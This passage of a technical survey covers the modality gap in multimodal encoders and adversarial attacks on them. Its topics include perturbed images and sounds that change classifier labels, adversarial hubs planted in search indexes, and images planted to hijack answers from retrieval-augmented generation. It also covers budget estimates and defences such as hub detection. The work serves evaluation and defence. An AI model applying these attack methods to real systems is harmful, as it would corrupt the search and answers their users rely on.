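Other experiments indicate that the loss can push the modalities apart. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other along the offset, rescaled them to length 1 and recalculated the loss on 5,000 pairs. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the original centroid distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap narrowed. At higher temperatures this increase gradually disappeared, and a smaller gap gave a lower loss.

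They then trained a model whose text embeddings they had rotated at the start to overlap the image embeddings. The distance between its image and text centroids grew from 0.04 to 0.75, while the ordinary model's grew from 1.19 to 1.30. The starting cones therefore affect the size of the gap, but a gap can form without them.

Pairs that the encoder ranks wrongly are a likely reason. In a simulation by Liang and colleagues with six image-text pairs, the barrier appeared when two pairs were mismatched and disappeared when the mismatch was removed. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, explain why such errors matter. At a low temperature, the loss for a wrongly ranked image is roughly

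$$\frac{\text{highest cosine with a wrong text}-\text{cosine with the correct text}}{\tau}$$

If an image has a cosine of 0.35 with the wrong text and 0.30 with the right one, and the temperature is 0.01, the contrastive loss is about 5. An encoder that cannot correct this error can roughly halve the loss by halving the differences between the image's cosines with all the texts. These cosines move closer together when the texts form a tight cluster away from the image, which is a modality gap.

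Mager and colleagues tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no starting gap and no difference in the kind of data. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' centroids still ended 0.75 apart, compared with only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. At the lower temperature, a linear classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding.

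They also changed the loss so that some of its wrong pairings compared an image with another image, or a text with another text. If the modalities drift apart under this loss, items of the same modality become closer than matched pairs, and the loss rises. When they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with 1% mixing, the centroid distance was 0.12, compared with 0.88 with the ordinary loss. Both models ranked the correct caption first for 75.8% of images. The two runs started from slightly different temperatures, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference in the gap.

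### Rival explanations

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024, *It's Not a Modality Gap*) attribute the gap to low uniformity, meaning the embeddings cover too little of the sphere. They shifted two image encoders' embeddings to overlap, then trained the encoders on pairs of identical photographs. The loss fell to zero, yet a linear classifier could separate the two encoders' embeddings perfectly. The reported distance between centroids was only 0.06. The printed formula squares the distance, so the true value may be about 0.24, which is still far below CLIP's. The experiment shows that perfect separation can arise without mismatched pairs or different modalities, but it does not show that a wide gap can.

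Their case for uniformity comes from fine-tuning CLIP with extra loss terms that spread the embeddings out and pull matched pairs together. With 128 dimensions, this reduced the reported centroid distance from 0.66 to 0.08. Pulling matched pairs together would narrow the gap by itself, so the result does not isolate the effect of uniformity. The gap also depends on the number of dimensions. With the ordinary loss, the reported distance was 0.10 in 32 dimensions and 0.31 in 64.

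Yi and colleagues instead studied the lowest loss an encoder could reach with unlimited data. They proved that the gap is zero at this optimum, even if each modality must stay within a cone. The gap remains only if the modalities have collapsed into different subspaces, each leaving some directions of the space unused. For two hyperplanes (flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space), the gap shrinks to the smallest angle the encoder can achieve between them. As evidence, they showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings each vary in only part of the space, and that these parts only partly overlap.

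In this analysis, temperature has no direct effect on the final gap, which seems to contradict Liang and Mager. The results differ partly because Yi and colleagues describe an ideal endpoint, while the experiments measure where real training stops, with finite batches and encoders that make errors. Chowers and colleagues also dispute the role of collapse, because a gap remained in their simulations when the embeddings varied equally in all directions. Yi and colleagues leave open what causes the collapse, so their theorem only partly explains the gap.

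Schrodi and colleagues propose another cause, information imbalance. A photograph usually contains much more than its caption mentions, and one caption can suit many photographs, so the encoder cannot place every image exactly on its text. The experiments with two image encoders show that a gap can form without this imbalance. The imbalance could still widen the gap in real data by making errors more common or, as Yi and colleagues suggest, by causing the collapse.

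Chowers and colleagues try to rule imbalance out with an example of two images that share one caption, and conclude that the loss is lowest only when all three embeddings coincide. This appears to be a mistake. If d₁ and d₂ are the caption's distances from the two images, their loss works out to

$$\log 2+\log\!\left(e^{(d_1-d_2)/2}+e^{(d_2-d_1)/2}\right)$$

This depends only on the difference between the distances. It is lowest whenever the caption is equally far from both images, whether that distance is 0 or 1, so the example neither favours nor removes a gap.

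The evidence favours a combination of causes for CLIP. The two encoders' embeddings start far apart, the loss is already low enough that it does little to pull them together, and a low temperature penalises errors in a way that keeps them separate. These experiments all used two separate encoders. A single-model encoder has no second set of random weights to create a second cone, but its training may still use a low temperature, so a gap could remain.

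### Evidence from audio

The offset is easier to separate from other differences in CLAP encoders. In *COMET*, Zhu and colleagues subtracted each modality's mean and then looked for pairs of directions, one for captions and one for sounds, along which matched items vary together most strongly. The leading pairs correspond to recognisable content such as speech, machinery, or traffic with birdsong.

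Zhu and colleagues tested the 1,024 pairs of directions on Clotho recordings they had not used to find them. The pairs added an average of 0.194 to the similarity between a matched sound and caption, and the first 100 pairs accounted for 0.193 of that. These figures cover only the variation around the means, and the offset between the means is a separate term. The other 924 pairs still hold roughly 17% of the captions' variation and 13% of the sounds', which the researchers regard as a second source of the modality gap.

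SLAP, the music-text encoder from Guinot and colleagues, tests the role of the wrong pairings by leaving them out of training. Each modality has an encoder that learns by gradient descent and a slowly updated copy of it. A small extra network takes the learning encoder's output and predicts the outputs of both modalities' copies. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between each prediction and the copy's output, with no term that pushes a sound away from an unrelated caption.

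SLAP had a smaller gap than a CLAP model that Guinot and colleagues trained on the same 260,000 music tracks with the same encoder architecture. It also retrieved captions slightly better. In one test, it ranked the correct caption in the top five for 18.1% of tracks, against 14.9% for CLAP. The smaller gap supports the view that the push from wrong pairings helps maintain the gap, but SLAP also adds the prediction network and a loss within each modality, either of which could contribute.

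### Why an orthogonal offset leaves rankings unchanged

Suppose a system ranks candidates x_1, x_2 and so on by their distance from a query y. Let v be a vector at right angles to every difference between two candidates. The dot product v · x_j then has the same value c for all of them. If every candidate moves by αv, where α is any number, its squared distance from the query becomes

$$\|y-x_j-\alpha v\|^2=\|y-x_j\|^2-2\alpha\,v\cdot y+2\alpha c+\alpha^2\|v\|^2$$

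The last three terms do not depend on j, so every squared distance changes by the same amount and the candidates stay in the same order. This is Theorem 3.5 of Chowers and colleagues. It also holds for cosine similarity. If the candidates had length 1 before the move, they all have the same length after it, so rescaling them does not change their order.

An attacker who wants to change a ranking can therefore ignore an orthogonal offset. Suppose an image's correct label is x_a and the attacker's label is x_b. The attacker's label moves ahead once the image's embedding has shifted far enough in the direction x_b − x_a. The shortest shift that achieves this has length

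$$\frac{y\cdot x_a-y\cdot x_b}{\|x_a-x_b\|}$$

In ImageBind, the average cosine between an image and a label is 0.288 for the correct label and 0.089 for a random one, a difference of about 0.20. If the two label embeddings are 1 apart, shifting the image embedding by 0.20 is enough to make the two cosines equal, while the distance from the image to the attacker's label is typically 1.35. The shift is perpendicular to the offset, so the image can be assigned the wrong label without moving closer to the text region as a whole. With many labels, the attacker's label must have a higher cosine than every other label, which may take a somewhat larger shift.

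The result depends on all candidates having the same coordinate along the offset. A search index that stores both images and texts breaks this condition because its candidates differ in that direction. The offset can then determine whether an image or a text ranks first. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that accepts matches only above a fixed cosine, since the order can stay the same while every cosine changes.

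### How far real encoders depart from orthogonality

In real encoders, the offset is only approximately orthogonal to each embedding's deviation from its mean. Chowers and colleagues plot the cosine between the two and describe the values as nearly 0 across several models and datasets. These small values are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

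Even a cosine of 0.04 can change a ranking. If two candidates are 1 apart and the offset is 0.82 long, moving both by the whole offset changes the difference between their scores by 0.82 × 0.04, or about 0.03. That would rarely overturn a lead of 0.20, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar labels whose cosines differ by 0.01.

As a more direct test, Yi and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings along the offset and measured how often the smaller of two CLIP models still chose the correct label. They compared this with a projection that keeps only the directions both modalities share. The table lists each accuracy, followed by the angle between the two means.

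| Test set | Original | Shifted along the offset | Projected onto shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 89.0% at 75° | 81.0% at 7° | 86.4% at 5° |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 65.2% at 74° | 54.5% at 31° | 64.5% at 30° |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 63.3% at 71° | 60.4% at 52° | 62.5% at 50° |

If CLIP's offset were exactly orthogonal to the differences between the labels, the shift would not have changed accuracy. Accuracy fell by 3 to 11 percentage points, so the offset overlaps with those differences. The projection narrowed the gap by as much but lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, so most of the loss came from how the shift altered the embeddings rather than from the narrower gap.

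For audio, Zhu and colleagues removed the means entirely and kept only the 100 leading directions. On Clotho, the share of captions that retrieved the correct recording first fell only from 17.4% to 17.3%. When they applied the means and directions from Clotho to AudioCaps, the share of recordings that retrieved a correct caption first fell from 40.7% to 35.0%. Removing the offset may not have caused that second fall, because the procedure discards more than the offset, but it shows that a correction from one dataset can fail on another.

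To make rankings more stable under noise, Chowers and colleagues avoid the overlap by removing the part of the offset that lies in the candidates' subspace and shifting only by the remainder. As the theorem predicts, this left accuracy unchanged in their classification tests. They acknowledge that the remainder can be far shorter than the whole offset. A thousand labels can vary in all 512 dimensions of a space, and then no direction is exactly orthogonal to them. Their alternative ignores directions in which the candidates barely vary, and in one setting it lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

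An evaluator can check the overlap by calculating g · (x_i − x_j) for pairs of deployed candidates and comparing the values with the top result's usual lead. If the values are much smaller than the lead, the offset offers almost no protection against an attack on the ranking. If they are similar in size, moving along the offset would favour some candidates over others, which an attacker could also use.

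## Deciding what counts as reaching the target

Target alignment rises step by step during an attack, so an evaluator has to decide when the input has reached its target. The options are a fixed level of target alignment, first place in a ranking, or an output that shows the target's content. This choice can greatly change the success rate. One set of perturbed images succeeded 98% of the time in a classifier and 0% in an image generator.

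### Alignment, rank or output

A fixed level of alignment is the easiest criterion to apply because it needs only the encoder. Sawai and Zhou saved each perturbed image when its cosine with the target text first reached a set level, such as 0.3 or 0.5, which let them compare attacks at equal alignment. But the level means little without a reference, since a cosine of 0.3 is about what ImageBind gives a photograph and its correct label, and twice what AudioCLIP gives.

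Ranking first is a suitable test of success for classifiers and search engines, because it matches what their users see. If a search engine shows several results, ranking in the top five or ten may be enough.

When success depends on a model's output, the evaluation needs a way to decide whether that output matches the target. For image generation, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate classifier on each generated picture and checked whether it chose the attacker's label. For captions, Sawai and Zhou compared the generated text with 1,000 labels and counted a success if the target was among the ten nearest. Captions of unperturbed images met this test about 2% of the time, so an attack success rate of 2% would show no effect. The generator's performance on clean images is also a useful reference. When Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from clean photographs, the classifier recognised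 the original subject in only 42% of them.

Some systems need two criteria. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds stored documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) therefore tested separately whether the search returned a planted image and whether the language model, given that image, produced the attacker's answer. With the embedding model GME, they gave the language model one image meant to affect every query, and it produced the attacker's answer almost word for word. But the search never ranked that image first, so the attack would usually have failed in practice.

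### The ranking margin

For a classifier, the ranking margin is the target's score minus the highest score of any other candidate:

$$m = f(x')\cdot c_t-\max_{j\neq t} f(x')\cdot c_j$$

Here f(x′) is the embedding of the perturbed input, c_t is the embedding of the target label, and the other c_j are the embeddings of the other labels. The target ranks first when m is positive, which is the success condition Sawai and Zhou use. The test for whether the target ranks in the top k uses the k-th highest score among the other labels instead of the maximum.

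When an attacker plants a perturbed image in a search index, the image is one of the candidates and the user's query q is fixed. With d_j as the embeddings of the existing items, the margin becomes

$$m(q)=q\cdot f(x')-\max_j q\cdot d_j$$

The second term is now the highest score among the existing items, which the perturbation cannot change. In the classifier, the attacker can also gain by lowering the leading label's score.

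In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of relative target when they planted images in a knowledge base of 481,782 image-text records. The system wrote a caption for each new image and searched by the sum of the image and caption embeddings, but the attacker controlled only the image. To compensate for the caption's effect, they set the image's target score at the best existing record's score plus a safety margin. Their final criterion was whether a previously correct answer became wrong. When the attacker knew the query in advance and planted three images for it, this happened for 77.6% of queries on average.

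### Why the score to beat is low

The modality gap separates matched images and texts as well as unmatched ones. Because genuine matches are far from the target text, a perturbed image can rank above them while still far from that text.

Suppose an attacker wants an unrelated photograph to rank first in ImageBind for the text "a photo of a dog". The clean photograph has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the text, and real photographs of dogs have about 0.29. The perturbed photograph therefore has to exceed roughly 0.29, an increase of 0.20, whereas matching the text embedding exactly would take an increase of 0.91. Its Euclidean distance from the text only has to fall from 1.35 to 1.19, or by 12%.

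A wider modality gap does not necessarily make the target harder to reach. If the gap lowers the cosine similarities of matched and unmatched pairs equally, the attack starts from a lower score, but the score it must beat falls by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with query-only access show how low the score can be. The table compares their attacks' average alignment with that of matched pairs.

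| Encoder and downstream system | Matched pairs | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, classification | 0.29 | 0.26 | 98% |
| ImageBind, image generation | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0% |
| ImageBind, image generation after a longer search | 0.29 | 0.37 | 38% |
| AudioCLIP, classification | 0.14 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Amazon's Titan, classification | 0.47 | 0.40 | 30% |
| Amazon's Titan, classification with a prepared starting image | 0.47 | 0.42 | 42% |

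For ImageBind and AudioCLIP, the classification runs stopped once the classifier gave the attacker's label, so 0.26 and 0.17 are close to the scores the attack had to reach. The ImageBind value is slightly below the matched pairs' average, probably because the search was also designed to move the image away from the other labels. A fixed alignment is a poor way to compare encoders, because attacks on Titan averaged 0.42 but succeeded less than half the time, while 0.17 was enough in AudioCLIP.

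The average cosine of matched pairs is only a rough guide to the score an attack needs, because the correct match does not always rank first. In ImageBind, sounds have an average cosine of 0.109 with their correct labels, and the correct label ranks first for only 23% of them. Perturbed sounds with the same average cosine to their targets succeeded 13% of the time, and those with an average of 0.28 succeeded 67% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report both the attack's success rate and how often genuine matches pass the same test.

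### When a low alignment is not enough

Strong competitors raise the score an adversarial input must beat, and even an index with no genuine match can contain an unrelated item that scores well by chance. If ImageBind's unmatched cosines follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 1,000 independent items would score about 0.25. The best of 480,000 would score about 0.33, which is higher than the score of a typical matched pair. These figures are rough because real items are not independent, but they show that a result from a small test collection can overstate success in a large index.

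Success also depends on whether the candidates are texts or images. Sawai and Zhou used perturbed images to search 1,000 real photographs, one for each label. The target's photograph ranked first for 14% of the perturbed images at an alignment of 0.3 with the target text, and for 44% at 0.5. Classification against text labels was already 100% successful at 0.5. The attack raised the image's cosine with the target text, but this search depends on its cosine with the target's photograph, which must outrank a photograph of the image's original class.

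With an absolute threshold, the system accepts any match above a fixed cosine, so candidates no longer compete with each other. An operator could in principle set the threshold high enough to stop most attacks, but a threshold of 0.5 between images and texts in ImageBind would also reject practically every genuine match. Absolute thresholds work better against attacks when both inputs are images, as in a filter for near-identical pictures, because genuine matches then have cosines close to 1 and the threshold can be set high.

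Image generators don't choose from a list of candidates, so an attack cannot succeed just by making the target score slightly higher than the alternatives. At an alignment of 0.26, the success rate was only 3%, even when Zhang and colleagues counted any result with the target among the judge's top five labels. At 0.37, the success rate rose to 58% by this looser test and 38% by the stricter one, close to the 42% for clean photographs.

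Sawai and Zhou found a similar pattern with the same generator. They counted a success if the target was in the top ten of 1,000 labels. The success rate was 24% at an alignment of 0.3, 57% at 0.4 and 81% at 0.7.

A perturbed image can match the cosine of a genuine pair without lying among genuine images of the target. Two image embeddings can each have a cosine of 0.29 with the same text but point in very different directions, with a cosine as low as −0.83 between them. A classifier that compares scores ignores most of that difference, but a generator receives the whole embedding, so its position can affect captions and generated images even when the cosine with the text is the same.

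### Adversarial hubs

An attacker can also target many queries at once. In high-dimensional spaces, some items are naturally close to many unrelated queries, and these natural hubs are a known problem in search engines. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small perturbation could turn an ordinary image into a much stronger hub in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*.

One experiment used 5,000 COCO photographs as the index and 25,000 captions as queries. Each hub was a photograph perturbed toward the average embedding of 100 random captions, with full access to the encoder and a budget of 16/255. The hub was then added to the index and scored by how many captions returned it first. Over 100 repetitions with ImageBind, the hub ranked first for an average of more than 21,000 captions, while the most common natural hub ranked first for 102.

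The criterion again affects how serious the damage looks. The share of captions whose top result was a correct photograph fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with a correct photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. The second drop is small because a single hub takes one place and moves the results below it down by one.

### How far low scores explain hubs

Low scores for genuine matches explain much of this result. In ImageBind, the average cosine between a photograph and its own caption was 0.311, while the hub's average cosine with the captions was 0.392, so the hub was closer to a typical caption than the correct photograph was. The hub also had to score higher than the best of the other 4,999 photographs, so the score it needed was slightly higher than the averages suggest.

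However, a hub also needs the queries to be close together. If h is the hub's embedding, q_i are the n query embeddings and m_q is their mean, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h\cdot q_i=h\cdot m_q\leq \|m_q\|$$

A hub's average cosine with the queries cannot exceed the length of the queries' mean vector. If the queries pointed evenly in all directions, this length would be near zero and no image could be close to all of them, even if genuine matches scored very low. In ImageBind, the length was 0.454, well above the cosine of 0.311 for matched pairs.

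The offset between modalities also helps the hub. The hub moves toward the text region while the other photographs stay where they are, so the candidates no longer have the same coordinate along the offset. A random photograph has an average cosine of only 0.014 with the captions, so nearly all of a correct photograph's score comes from matching content. The hub's higher score comes from what the captions have in common.

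Zhang, Suya and colleagues also tested hubs with image queries, where genuine matches should score higher. The hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the encoder. This fits the explanation, but the test used an index of just 200 bird photographs, so the change of modality may not account for the whole difference.

In an independent comparison of CLIP with newer embedding models, Shereen and colleagues perturbed one page image to match as many queries as possible, using a collection of 1,000 document pages. The image ranked first for 90% to 98% of test queries with a large version of CLIP, but never with GME or ColPali, which are both built on vision-language models. Two-dimensional plots showed separate clusters of queries and pages for CLIP but not for the newer models. The researchers suggest that a universal hub is difficult to create in the newer models because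 no region contains all the queries.

The plots do not measure the gap, and the models differ in other ways. The newer ones ranked a correct page first for 58% and 67% of queries before the attack, compared with 21% for CLIP, so the hub faced stronger competition. ColPali also uses many embeddings per page and matches each part of the query to the most similar part of the page. When Shereen and colleagues replaced this "best match" rule with an average, the hub ranked first for 25% of queries. GME has a single embedding per page, so the matching rule cannot explain its result. Attacks on one chosen query still succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs with GME and 40% to 60% with ColPali, so a model that resists universal hubs can still be vulnerable to targeted attacks.

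### Mitigations for natural hubs

Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, an existing method that lowers the scores of items close to many typical queries. If s(q, j) is the cosine between query q and item j, the adjusted score is

$$s'(q,j)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,s(q,j))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,s(b,j))}$$

The sum covers the queries b in a stored bank that are most similar to the item, and β controls the strength of the correction. An item that scores highly with many of these queries has a large denominator, so it falls in the ranking. The table shows how often hubs ranked first for their target queries, including hubs aimed at a single concept.

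| Queries the hub targets | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0% |
| Captions containing a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Captions in one cluster of similar meaning | 100% | 95.3% |

The method stopped universal hubs from ranking first and slightly improved ordinary search. It did little against concept-specific hubs because the queries they target differ from the typical queries in the bank. It also takes a lot of computation, because the system must recalculate the corrections whenever someone adds an item. Otherwise, a new hub remains uncorrected until the next update. With a version that needs less computation, universal hubs ranked first for only 3.3% of queries but appeared in the top ten for 45.2%.

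Later work improves the correction for natural hubs. Pan (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, argues that a bank of queries alone gives poor estimates because queries are distributed differently from the stored items, and adds a second bank to represent those items. *NeighborRetr* (2025) reduces hubs during training instead. Both papers report better ordinary retrieval, but those results don't show how well the methods would resist a hub aimed at one concept.

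Another approach is to find the hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) runs many queries and flags items that appear in the results unusually often or across unrelated topics. In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, a review of the ten most suspicious items found nine of the hubs, and a review of 20 found all ten. The scan found no concept-specific hubs when the index also contained 15 harmless universal hubs, which filled the review list. Scans restricted to the targeted topic found them all, but a defender would have to include that topic among those scanned. Habler and colleagues created the hubs directly as embeddings, without the limits of perturbing a real image, and did not test attackers who try to avoid detection.

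## Estimating the perturbation budget from the starting distance

The increase in alignment an attack needs is the success threshold minus the input's starting alignment. The perturbation budget required for that increase depends on how strongly the encoder responds to small changes in the input. In published results, this response varies far more between encoders and input types than the starting distance does.

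### The first-order estimate

Let A(x) be the target alignment of an input x, that is, the cosine similarity between its embedding and the target's. The gradient of A has one entry for each pixel or audio value, which gives the rate at which alignment rises as that value increases. For a small change δ to the input,

$$A(x+\delta)\approx A(x)+\sum_k \delta_k\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_k}$$

No δ_k may be larger than ε in size. The sum is therefore greatest when every value moves by the full ε, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. Each value then adds ε times the absolute size of its gradient entry, so

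$$\text{rise}\approx \varepsilon\, S,\qquad S=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_k}\right|,\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{needed}}\approx\frac{a^*-a_0}{S}$$

Here a_0 is the starting alignment, a* is the alignment that counts as reaching the target, and S is the local sensitivity. The estimate is first-order because it treats alignment as rising linearly.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved the same result for the training loss of a classifier. In their experiments, average gradient size tracked vulnerability closely, and training that kept gradients small also helped against multi-step attacks. They tested ordinary image classifiers, so gradient size may track vulnerability less closely in encoders with a shared embedding space.

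For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute gradient is 0.0005, S is about 75. Suppose the attack has to raise alignment by 0.20, roughly the difference between a random label and a correct one in ImageBind.

| Case | Required rise | Sensitivity S | Estimated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 | 75 | 0.7/255 |
| Starting alignment 0.05 lower | 0.25 | 75 | 0.85/255 |
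| Encoder ten times less sensitive | 0.20 | 7.5 | 6.8/255 |

The starting alignments for ImageBind's photographs have a standard deviation of 0.05. A difference of that size changes the perturbation budget by a quarter, whereas a tenfold difference in sensitivity changes it tenfold.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. If all the gradient entries in the baseline case were equally large, random changes of plus or minus 0.7/255 would typically shift alignment by about 0.0005, nearly 400 times less than the attack. An encoder's tolerance of ordinary camera noise is therefore a poor guide to the budget an attacker needs.

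Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in many common networks with untrained weights, the sensitivity S grows with the square root of the number of input values. They found that this growth persisted after training but faded under strong regularisation, which penalises large gradients. If this growth holds for a given encoder, moving from 224 by 224 pixels to 448 by 448 would double S and halve the budget.

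For a classifier, the quantity that has to rise is the lead of the target label over the label currently in first place. If their embeddings are c_t and c_a, this lead is f(x) · (c_t − c_a), and the same derivation gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{needed}}\approx\frac{f(x)\cdot(c_a-c_t)}{\sum_k\left|\partial\big[f(x)\cdot(c_t-c_a)\big]/\partial x_k\right|}$$

This formula uses only the difference between the two labels, so an offset shared by all the texts does not affect the estimate. If a third label overtakes both along the way, the attack needs a somewhat larger budget.

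### A guaranteed lower bound

The first-order estimate can be too high or too low. A Lipschitz constant gives a firm lower limit. It is a number L such that the embedding never moves further than Lε when no input value changes by more than ε. The target embedding has length 1, so alignment cannot rise by more than the distance the input's embedding moves. It follows that

$$a^*-a_0\le L\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{needed}}\ge\frac{a^*-a_0}{L}$$

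Lu uses a similar inequality to justify a defence that limits how far perturbed embeddings move. Lu's inequality also covers embeddings of other lengths, and for embeddings of length 1 it is half as strict.

The bound is usually too loose to be useful. L has to hold for every input, including ones far more sensitive than the image in question. It also counts movement in every direction, although only movement toward the target helps the attacker. The simplest way to calculate L is to multiply together the largest possible amplification of each layer, which usually overestimates it because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most. If this calculation gave an L of 7,500 for the illustrative encoder, 100 times its local sensitivity, the guaranteed minimum budget would be 0.007/255, a hundredth of the estimated budget.

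In *Adversarial Illusions*, Zhang and colleagues note that methods for certifying robustness apply to classification tasks and do not carry over directly to an encoder whose downstream uses are unknown. They knew of no multimodal encoder that used these methods, and they doubt that any single ε could serve as the limit for a robustness guarantee. In their examples, one image still looked like the original after changes of more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another showed something different after smaller changes.

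### Photographs and thermal images

The most complete published figures for testing the estimate come from the same study, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at USENIX Security in 2024. The table shows average target alignment at each budget for attacks with full access to the encoder. The brackets show the share of inputs that received the attacker's label.

| Budget | ImageBind, photographs | AudioCLIP, photographs | ImageBind, thermal images |
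|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 (0%) | 0.067 (1%) | 0.053 (32%) |
| 1/255 | 0.574 (93%) | 0.356 (90%) | 0.068 (39%) |
| 4/255 | 0.868 (100%) | 0.651 (100%) | 0.165 (87%) |
| 8/255 | 0.924 (100%) | 0.732 (100%) | 0.284 (100%) |
| 16/255 | 0.955 (100%) | 0.784 (100%) | 0.421 (100%) |
| 32/255 | 0.969 (100%) | 0.807 (100%) | 0.558 (100%) |

The thermal classifier has only two labels and makes mistakes on clean images, so it already outputs the attacker's label 32% of the time without a perturbation.

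With ImageBind, the photographs gained 0.485 in alignment at a budget of 1/255. This implies an average sensitivity of about 124 over that range, or 0.0008 per pixel value, so the 0.0005 in the illustration is a realistic order of magnitude. If alignment rose steadily up to that budget, a rise of 0.20 would take about 0.4/255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels of 1/255, so an attacker could instead change fewer than half the values by one level each.

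For larger rises, the straight-line estimate is far too high. A sensitivity of 124 would raise alignment by 7.8 at 16/255, but a cosine cannot exceed 1, and the actual rise was 0.87. Part of the slowdown is geometric, because the cosine changes less per degree as two directions get closer. Converting the averages to angles removes this effect. The first level of budget (1/255) turned the embeddings about 30 degrees toward their targets, while the 16 extra levels between 16/255 and 32/255 turned them only about 3 degrees. Either the encoder responded less as the perturbation grew, or the search failed to find the best use of the larger budget.

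For thermal images, the estimate is instead too high, because sensitivity starts low and then increases. Alignment rose by only 0.015 at 1/255, which suggests that a rise of 0.20 would take 14/255. Between 1/255 and 4/255, however, it rose about twice as fast per level, and interpolating between the reported values puts the actual budget near 7/255.

The thermal images and the photographs start almost equally far from their targets, at Euclidean distances of 1.38 and 1.35. Yet the thermal images needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 to reach 0.558, while the photographs reached 0.574 at 1/255. Starting distance cannot explain such a large difference in budget.

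The comparison also depends on how success is defined. To reach an alignment of about 0.56, thermal images needed roughly 32 times the budget that photographs did. When success was measured by the classifier's output, attacks on thermal images succeeded 87% of the time at 4/255, close to the 93% for photographs at 1/255. Thermal images have an average cosine similarity of only 0.076 with their correct labels, so the score an attack has to beat is also low.

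Budgets from attacks without a fixed limit are harder to interpret. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, adjusted photographs until their ImageBind embeddings matched short texts, and succeeded with all 992 of them. The largest change to any pixel value averaged between 0.03 and 0.09 (about 8/255 to 23/255), depending on the length of the text. These figures exceed 1/255 partly because the researchers sought a close match and not just a change of label. Their method also let a few pixels change far more than the rest. By their count, 4,500 pixels changed by more than 0.03, but only 25 by more than 0.1. The largest change in such an image therefore overstates the budget an attack would need if it spread the changes evenly.

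Salman and colleagues also note that the gradient of their loss is larger when the embeddings are further apart. Their loss is half the squared distance to the target, so when the target is far away, the loss falls faster but also starts higher. The larger gradient therefore does not make distant targets easier to reach.

### Sounds

For sounds, Zhang and colleagues used two datasets, one with short labels as targets and one with full captions. The brackets again show how often the attacker's target ranked first.

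| Budget | ImageBind, labels | ImageBind, captions | AudioCLIP, labels | AudioCLIP, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 (1%) | 0.025 (0%) | 0.051 (0%) | 0.083 (0%) |
| 0.005 | 0.109 (13%) | 0.126 (1%) | 0.344 (93%) | 0.414 (90%) |
| 0.01 | 0.277 (67%) | 0.332 (48%) | 0.362 (98%) | 0.442 (95%) |
| 0.05 | 0.776 (100%) | 0.864 (99%) | 0.398 (99%) | 0.473 (99%) |
| 0.1 | 0.866 (100%) | 0.930 (99%) | 0.406 (99%) | 0.480 (99%) |
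| 0.5 | 0.913 (100%) | 0.958 (99%) | 0.414 (99%) | 0.487 (99%) |

The two encoders' budgets are not comparable, because ImageBind's apply to a spectrogram and AudioCLIP's to the sound wave. Spectrogram values are in decibels, so adding a fixed amount to one multiplies the energy of the sound at that frequency and moment. Adding the same number to the sound wave changes the signal by a fixed amount, which is easy to hear in a quiet passage and perhaps inaudible in a loud one. If the wave runs from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.5 allows noise at half the maximum amplitude. An attacker who changes a spectrogram must also turn it back into a playable recording before submitting it to an ordinary service, and the conversion may lose some of the perturbation. AudioCLIP's 93% success at a budget of 0.005, against ImageBind's 13%, therefore does not show that AudioCLIP is more vulnerable.

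Comparisons within one encoder are sound. For ImageBind with labels, the straight-line estimate works fairly well over a wide range. The first row with a perturbation implies a sensitivity of about 20 per unit of ε. At that rate, reaching 0.277 would take a budget of 0.014 (the actual budget was 0.01), and reaching 0.776 would take 0.039 (the actual budget was 0.05).

In AudioCLIP, average alignment levels off as the budget grows. For labels, the smallest budget raised it from 0.051 to 0.344, but a budget 100 times larger added only 0.07. For captions, it levels off near 0.49. If an attack had to reach an alignment of 0.5 to count as arriving at its target, most of these attacks would fail at every budget, even though the attacker's target ranked first at least 90% of the time.

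One possible cause is that AudioCLIP's sound embeddings use only some of the directions in the shared space. If P projects a vector onto those directions, then for a target embedding t,

$$\cos(f(x),t)=f(x)\cdot Pt\le\|Pt\|$$

A target with only 0.41 of its length in the directions available to sounds cannot have an alignment above 0.41 with any sound. An evaluator can calculate this limit from a large sample of clean sounds, although perturbed sounds might reach directions that clean ones do not. If the limit is well above the observed ceiling, the search is the more likely cause of the ceiling.

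### The initial-alignment conjecture

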